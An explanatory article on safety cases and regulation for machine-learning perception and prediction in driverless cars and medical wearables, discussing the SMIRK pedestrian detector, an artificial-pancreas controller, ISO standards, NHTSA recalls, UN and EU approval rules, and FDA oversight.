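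The complete system had to pass 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects. The team chose them from 2,430 and 324 possible combinations, respectively, so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared at least once. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%. This is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two conditions, but it could miss faults that require three. It also provides little information about failure rates. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs had been a random sample with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 6%.

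SMIRK's monitor rejects images that it cannot redraw well. It is meant to prevent ghost braking, so the car does not brake for objects the monitor rejects. Once the monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever the later images show. The monitor reduces false detections but risks causing another critical misclassification, a missed pedestrian. If it rejects a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume at 60 metres, the car will not brake for that person at 20 metres either. The team switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

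Borg and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient for this component in this domain, but they stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not somebody lying on the road, and the simulator's catalogue has no girls or female road workers. The team names simulated data as a particular weakness for the non-pedestrian examples. A detector that ignores cones and cubes might still mistake a deer or a bin bag for a pedestrian and brake.

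### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar case for an insulin controller. A neural network uses an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data to predict glucose for the next 30 minutes. A conventional algorithm then sets the dose.

The network predicts a glucose level, and the controller classifies it as safe or too low, because it must stop insulin when predicted glucose falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 70 mg/dL and the network predicts 75 when the true value will be 65, an error of only 10 mg/dL makes the controller treat a dangerous low as safe.

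The safety case claims that the dosing algorithm is safe as long as the predictions are accurate, and that the predictor is accurate enough. Engineers can check each claim separately, but "accurate" must mean the same thing in both. For example, a low average error does not show that the predictor is accurate enough for a dosing algorithm that relies on every prediction being accurate.

On simulated patients, the root mean square error was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12. But 99.75% of the readings were in the normal range and only 0.11% were low. A network that was wrong by 30 mg/dL on the low readings and by 3 on all the others would have a root mean square error of about 3.2 mg/dL, so it would easily pass despite being useless for preventing low glucose.

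Bagheri and colleagues then used a verification tool to check whether the network followed physiological rules, such as that insulin lowers glucose and that glucose cannot jump too far in five minutes. The network violated every rule they tested. They conclude that a prediction algorithm with high precision is not necessarily correct.

They then narrowed the rules by trial and error until some of them held, which makes the successful proofs much weaker evidence. In one version of the insulin rule, recent glucose is between 211 and 220 mg/dL and the wearer receives a large dose without food. The network passes if it predicts at most 230 mg/dL half an hour later. A network that predicted a rise from 215 to 228 would pass, even though it would have learned the opposite of the original rule. None of the proofs they list covers recent readings below 109 mg/dL, where an overdose is most dangerous.

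A larger network avoided some of the smaller one's rule violations but introduced a new one, so proofs don't carry over when developers change the network. One proof for the larger network took 16 days.

| Kind of evidence | SMIRK | Artificial pancreas |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulated scenes with eight human figures | 20 simulated patients over 40 days |
| Test of the model | Misses and false detections, by distance and group | Average prediction error |
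| Formal proof | None | Narrowed physiological rules |
| Test of the complete system | 38 scenarios, each also run with random changes | None |
| Real-world use | None | None |

Formal proofs were possible in the pancreas case because engineers can write down the relevant rules of physiology. But insulin affects each wearer differently, so Bagheri and colleagues mark where engineers must fill in details for one patient or a defined population. The evidence would not cover exercise, elderly patients or anyone over 118 kg, because the data included none of these. They also left the claim about deployment undeveloped, so the case does not yet show what happens when the pump acts on a wrong prediction.

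### Wider arguments, and systems without labels

In 2025 Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AMLAS, proposed a wider structure called the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. It draws on established safety practice and covers the whole system in its social setting, with the trained model as only one part, and it includes ethical questions such as fairness and privacy. This puts more weight on who is affected by misclassifications, because a detector could meet an overall limit on misses while missing children far more often than adults.

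*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how developers of general-purpose AI have also taken up safety cases since 2024. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have built a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out harmful cyber attacks. This kind of argument is of little use for a car or an insulin pump, which must be able to brake or deliver insulin and can therefore do so at the wrong time.

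The newest driving systems create a more basic problem for AMLAS. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language, such as "overtake the van", directly into driving actions. Like other end-to-end systems, it may output no labels, in which case engineers have no confusion matrix for identifying dangerous errors.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable argument patterns. One supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes or reversing. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so engineers have to label each combination of instruction and situation. The paper also extends the usual hazard analysis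 with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system follows a safe instruction.

The patterns thus replace the class of an object with a verdict on an instruction. Engineers could count four outcomes again:

| | System obeys | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instruction | Critical error | Correct |
| Safe instruction | Correct | Needless refusal, occasionally dangerous |

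This replacement covers only part of what a label did. Suppose a passenger says "overtake" and the system fails to detect an oncoming car, so it overtakes. The table records a critical error but does not show whether the system missed the car or detected it and misjudged the gap. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian when nobody has given an instruction, the error does not appear in the table.

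Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator using only a camera. Their safety case includes a separate goal that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly, but neither pattern explains how to support that goal. The team plans to address inconsistent perception and ambiguous instructions in later work. Until then, engineers would have to test the driving itself, for example by measuring how close the car comes to pedestrians. Such tests can expose a dangerous error without identifying its cause.

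### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe the resulting danger as confirmation bias. People favour evidence for what they already believe, and this has contributed to severe accidents.

In the pancreas case, even researchers who reported their failures openly adjusted the rules until the network passed. The data also had to include patients with frequent low and high glucose, and the researchers marked this requirement as met although only about one reading in 400 was outside the normal range. A reviewer with no stake in the result might have marked it as unmet.

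One remedy is to write the doubts into the safety case next to the claims. For SMIRK, one doubt could be that the monitor might permanently reject a real pedestrian. The team would have to answer it with evidence, such as the number of pedestrians rejected in the tests, or mark it as unanswered. Specialists disagree about whether answering a doubt should increase confidence in the argument or only restore the confidence it had before. The argument for an increase is stronger when the doubt came from someone who did not write the safety case, because its writers can list objections that they already know how to answer.

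Some methods calculate a confidence score for the whole safety case, but the score can depend on how the writer divides the argument into sub-claims. If a claim needs ten independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, multiplying the probabilities gives about 60%. Merging them into two sub-claims at 95% each would give about 90%, with no new evidence. Diemert and colleagues report that two other researchers tried to reproduce published examples of such methods and mostly failed or got implausible results.

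Practitioners seem to share these reservations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and most preferred judgement in words to numerical scores. They most commonly checked a case by having colleagues review it, recording doubts and using checklists. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so other industries may work differently.

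Review helps most when the reviewers are free to reject the safety case. Reviewers from several organisations carried out two formal inspections of SMIRK, one of its requirements and one of its data specification, but all the organisations were partners in the project. This is better than having the developers check their own work, though a regulator or a rival company would probably look harder for reasons to reject the case.

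A sound safety case can also become false later. For example, the claim that Waymo's cars stayed stopped behind a stopped school bus might have had good evidence until the software update of August 2025. If each piece of evidence is labelled with the software version it came from, an update can automatically reopen every claim that depends on evidence from an earlier version. Reports from the road can also reopen claims. For instance, if a monitor starts rejecting many more images than it did in testing, that casts doubt on the claim that the test data resemble real use.

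Few organisations appear to have made this connection. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine-learning systems in general and found that developers' tools rarely link what monitors detect to the evidence that auditors use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use. The problem will be harder for a pump that keeps learning from its wearer, because the model could change before anyone finishes reviewing the previous version. Bagheri and colleagues list safety cases for such models as an open problem.

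## What regulators require in the two sectors

SMIRK ran only in a simulator, so its developers could decide for themselves how much evidence was enough. A company that sells a real car or pump shares that decision with regulators. In the United States, a company can put a driverless car on the road without federal approval of the driving software, but it needs the FDA's permission to sell an insulin controller. In Europe, it needs approval for both.

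### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, four published standards apply to the error, and each requires different work from the developers.

| Standard | Subject | Work on the missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | Show that a broken camera, a memory error or a software bug is unlikely to cause the miss |
| ISO 21448 | Performance that falls short without a fault | Find out that dark coats at dusk trigger misses, reduce the risk and look for triggers nobody knows about |
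| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Write requirements for the network, check that the data include dark coats at dusk, and keep checking for errors in use |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Argue from evidence that the car is acceptably safe even though it sometimes misses people |

ISO 26262 includes numerical targets for hardware. At its strictest level, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. The standard has no such target for cases where a neural network works as built but fails to detect a person.

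Under ISO 21448, which covers that case, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They shrink the known hazardous group by improving the system or narrowing its operational design domain, and they use test drives and simulation to find hazardous scenarios they hadn't thought of. They stop when the remaining risk meets a criterion they have chosen and justified themselves.

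ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 because neither older standard covers training data in much detail. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its steps resemble those of AMLAS. UL 4600, from an American standards organisation, lists many topics that a safety case must either address or give a reason for omitting, and it calls for an independent assessment.

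None of the four sets a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, so two companies could follow all of them and still have detectors with very different miss rates. A universal limit would be hard to write, because the same miss can be fatal at one distance and irrelevant at another. Without a limit, though, a lot depends on the developers' judgement and on whoever checks it.

All four are also voluntary in the United States. Companies follow them because customers' contracts require it, or because a court might later ask whether they followed good practice. In Europe, a company can submit its work under these standards as evidence, but the approval authority decides whether that evidence satisfies the law.

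### Recalls and investigations in the United States

According to *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026), the federal government handles vehicle safety standards, exemptions and defects, while states handle licensing, traffic law and registration. Some states also require a permit or restrict where a driverless car may operate.

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards. These mostly cover physical equipment such as brakes, lights and wipers, and none of them tests a complete automated driving system. A company that adds its software to a car that already meets the standards therefore needs no federal approval. A car built without a steering wheel or pedals usually needs an exemption. Zoox applied for one on 5 June 2025 and received it on 4 August. Such an exemption excuses a vehicle from equipment rules but doesn't certify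 that its network recognises pedestrians.

Federal regulators therefore control classification errors mainly through defect law. A manufacturer that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix them free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall if the company refuses. The legal test is whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so NHTSA doesn't have to show that the network fell below some level of accuracy or identify which component failed. Waymo recalled its whole fleet after a single incident involving floodwater.

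This flexibility suits learned systems, whose failures are hard to list in advance. But someone has to notice the failure first, usually on a public road. An NHTSA order, streamlined in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes but not near misses.

NHTSA is also rewriting its guidance on automated driving, which will remain voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists safety cases, construction zones and remote assistance among the possible chapters. The agency is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027.

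### Approval before sale in Europe and under UN rules

European authorities must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. Since 2022, EU law has let them approve some fully automated vehicles, with a limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit only for automated valet parking, in which an empty car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

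The valet rules require a direct test of whether a car fails to detect people, which is rare in vehicle law. The tester places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just after a ramp, and the car must detect it and stop. The car must also remain stationary when the object is right beside it, a situation in which Zoox's cars could lose track of someone.

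The smallest relevant object is defined circularly, as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. A manufacturer whose detector struggles with toddlers could in principle specify something larger. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more tests, which should prevent this if it asks the right questions. Eight successes would also be weak evidence of how often the car fails. Even if the tests were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 31%.

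The United Nations is introducing general rules for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-standards forum adopted identical requirements under two treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), countries in the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, does not provide for mutual recognition.

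The 1958 version of the rules, Regulation No. 185, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it was a draft, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 member countries (at least 13) object. It was still a draft in mid-November 2026. Press reports differ on when the rules take effect, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month away, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

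The 1998 version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country should start that process but can decline by giving the forum its reasons in writing. The American vote in favour therefore doesn't introduce a requirement for approval before sale in the United States.

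Manufacturers under these rules must have an audited safety management system, use credible test methods, submit a safety case and monitor their cars after release. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This requirement applies to how the car drives, whether or not it classifies objects correctly, so a car that mistakes a pushed bicycle for a ridden one could comply if it stops in time.

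A guidance document on what evidence authorities accept and how the safety case is structured went to the forum for its session of 16 to 20 November. Other questions are less advanced. In October, Japan proposed discussing end-to-end networks, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a network made a mistake. The UK has asked whether the rules should cover what a car does when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive.

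The European Commission has proposed counting near misses as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Counting near misses could reveal that a detector is getting worse before anyone is hurt. It would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus, because the car need not come close to another vehicle.

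### When the FDA reviews a wearable

The rules for a wearable depend first on whether it is legally a medical device. Under American law, a product is a device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers intended use, meaning what the maker offers the product for, from the advertising, the labels and the app's screens.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA finalised its guidance on general-wellness products. According to The National Law Review's *FDA’s 2026 General Wellness Policy and What It Means for Manufacturers* (2026), a product qualifies if it is intended only for general wellness and poses little risk to anyone. The FDA then doesn't expect the maker to register it, follow the quality rules for devices or report malfunctions. A wearable that estimates blood pressure can qualify as long as it carries no claims about disease, doesn't replace medical care and doesn't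 prompt the wearer to change treatment.

Imagine a watch that estimates blood pressure from an optical sensor. The maker could present the output of the same network in several ways:

| What the maker tells the wearer | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "Your overnight trend is part of your recovery score" | Wellness product, if everything else about it fits |
| "Medical-grade blood pressure" | Probably a medical device |
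| "Signs of hypertension detected" | Medical device |
| "Take an extra tablet tonight" | Medical device |

The second row resembles a real dispute between the FDA and WHOOP, which makes a fitness band. In July 2025 the agency sent WHOOP a warning letter alleging that it had marketed its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature without the necessary clearance. The agency cited the feature's daily estimates and a promise of "medical grade" insights. A warning letter is an accusation, not a ruling, but this one shows that calling a product a wellness tool doesn't settle its regulatory status.

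If the wearer's true blood pressure is 160 and the watch shows 135, the error is the same in all four rows, but only in the last three would the maker have to show the FDA how often such errors happen. The policy relies on wellness users not treating the number as medical advice, but some will.

The FDA sets stricter requirements for medical devices as their risk rises, from class I to class III. Wearable defibrillators are in class III, which normally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Many insulin controllers are in class II, where a maker can usually get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class II devices may also have to meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device.

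In September 2026, the FDA formally created a device classification for software that uses machine learning to flag a possible heart condition. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reports that the classification had applied in practice since August 2023, starting with a product called Viz HCM. The software analyses measurements from routine medical care and suggests that a patient may need further tests for a single condition. Its output isn't a diagnosis, and the category excludes software meant to detect arrhythmias. A watch that warns of atrial fibrillation therefore belongs in a different category, a class II one that the FDA set up in 2018.

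### Changing an algorithm after clearance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new FDA review. This rule suits neural networks poorly because developers may want to retrain them every few months. Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. In such a plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new review.

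The value of a plan depends on the test it specifies. Suppose a pump maker plans to retrain its meal detector and promises that accuracy on 1,000 stretches of hidden test data will never fall.

| | Current version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed meals | 60 | 25 |
| False meals | 20 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 93% |

The retrained version passes, although it more than doubles the errors that lead to insulin doses when the patient has not eaten. A better plan would set a separate limit for each type of critical misclassification, or require testing the new network with the dosing algorithm on simulated patients before release.

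The FDA is still preparing more detailed guidance on AI-enabled devices. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include the final version, which covers what makers must submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. The FDA published the draft in January 2025, and it also plans a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

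### How the EU AI Act fits in

The EU's medical-device law also starts from the maker's intended purpose. For closed-loop systems, it is stricter than the American rules because it places therapeutic devices that diagnose the patient and act on the result in its highest risk class. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess such a device before it can be sold.

The AI Act adds a second set of requirements for "high-risk" AI, including data quality, human oversight, logging, accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

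Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical devices containing AI are high-risk under the EU AI Act because a notified body must assess them. The Act lists vehicle law in a separate part of its annex, so the high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

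| Product | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Neural insulin controller or wearable defibrillator | Directly, on top of device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Low-risk device that its maker may certify alone | Usually not as a medical device | None |
| Driverless car | Through future vehicle rules | Neither |
| AI safety component in a city's road-traffic control | Directly, as a stand-alone system | 2 December 2027 |

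A device lawfully on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. This spares makers from reassessing every old product at once, but it could discourage improvements. A maker that discovers a weakness in an old pump's neural network might put off retraining it if the new version would need a full assessment.

### The two sectors compared

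| | Evidence before sale | Reports afterwards | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | Company certifies the vehicle; no federal approval of the driving software | Certain crashes, and safety defects | No approval; a fix for a safety defect is a recall |
| Cars, EU and UN rules | Approval based on tests, audits and company documents, with a safety case under the new UN rules | Performance monitoring as well as serious events | Audited update process; changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
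| Medical wearables, US | FDA review for most class II and III devices | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | New review for significant changes, unless an accepted plan covers them |
| Medical wearables, EU | Notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices | Serious incidents, including some that nearly caused harm | Notified body reviews significant changes |
| Wellness wearables, US | None expected | None expected | None, while the claims and risk stay the same |

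American medical device law has one clear advantage over American car law, which is that a device maker must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt this time. Car companies have no such general duty. But a device maker can report only the malfunctions it learns about.

Review before sale is also less demanding than it sounds. Lunde found patient-outcome evaluations for only three of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Waymo needed no federal approval for its cars' software, yet there is far better outcome evidence for those cars than for any neural insulin controller. This is due more to the number of miles Waymo has driven and its decision to publish its mileage than to American regulation.

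### How strict review should be

Some existing requirements have little to do with whether a network recognises a pedestrian. NHTSA is revising its standards on windscreen wiping and defrosting for cars that have no driver to look through the windscreen. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency has also asked which other standards are no longer needed. Removing outdated standards would lower costs without making misclassification more likely, provided that the cameras are still kept clean.

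MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that makers should meet the AI requirements through medical-device law alone. Both laws require risk management and monitoring, so a maker could spend months documenting the same tests twice. The Commission can now set aside AI Act requirements that device law already covers, and a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. This seems reasonable if device law covers training data and robustness in as much detail as the AI Act does. If it doesn't, makers would have less paperwork, but the review would leave out the questions that matter most for a neural network.

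The best argument for lighter review is that if driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying their approval leads to more deaths. Requiring approval can also delay repairs. If an authority had had to approve Waymo's school-bus fix first, the faulty version might have stayed on the road longer. Similarly, patients might use a faulty pump for longer if its maker has found a dangerous error but must wait for permission to correct it.

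But a fast update can spread a new error as quickly as it removes an old one. The school-bus problem began with an update, so approving the original cars would not have prevented it. A required test of each release against known critical situations, such as a stopped school bus, might have helped. The test could run in hours and would not need an official's approval.

Reporting after sale works best when errors are easy to see. If a robotaxi brakes for obstacles that aren't there, passengers and other drivers complain, and the company can fix the fault before it does much harm. When a watch fails to flag high blood pressure, the wearer has nothing to report, and a stroke years later will rarely be traced to the watch. When a defibrillator misses a deadly rhythm, the first sign of the error may be a death. For errors like these, requiring evidence before sale is worth the delay, because later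 reports will arrive too late or not at all.

Crashes are visible, which favours the American approach to cars. But a regulator that relies on outcomes instead of approval should require companies to report mileage as well as crashes.
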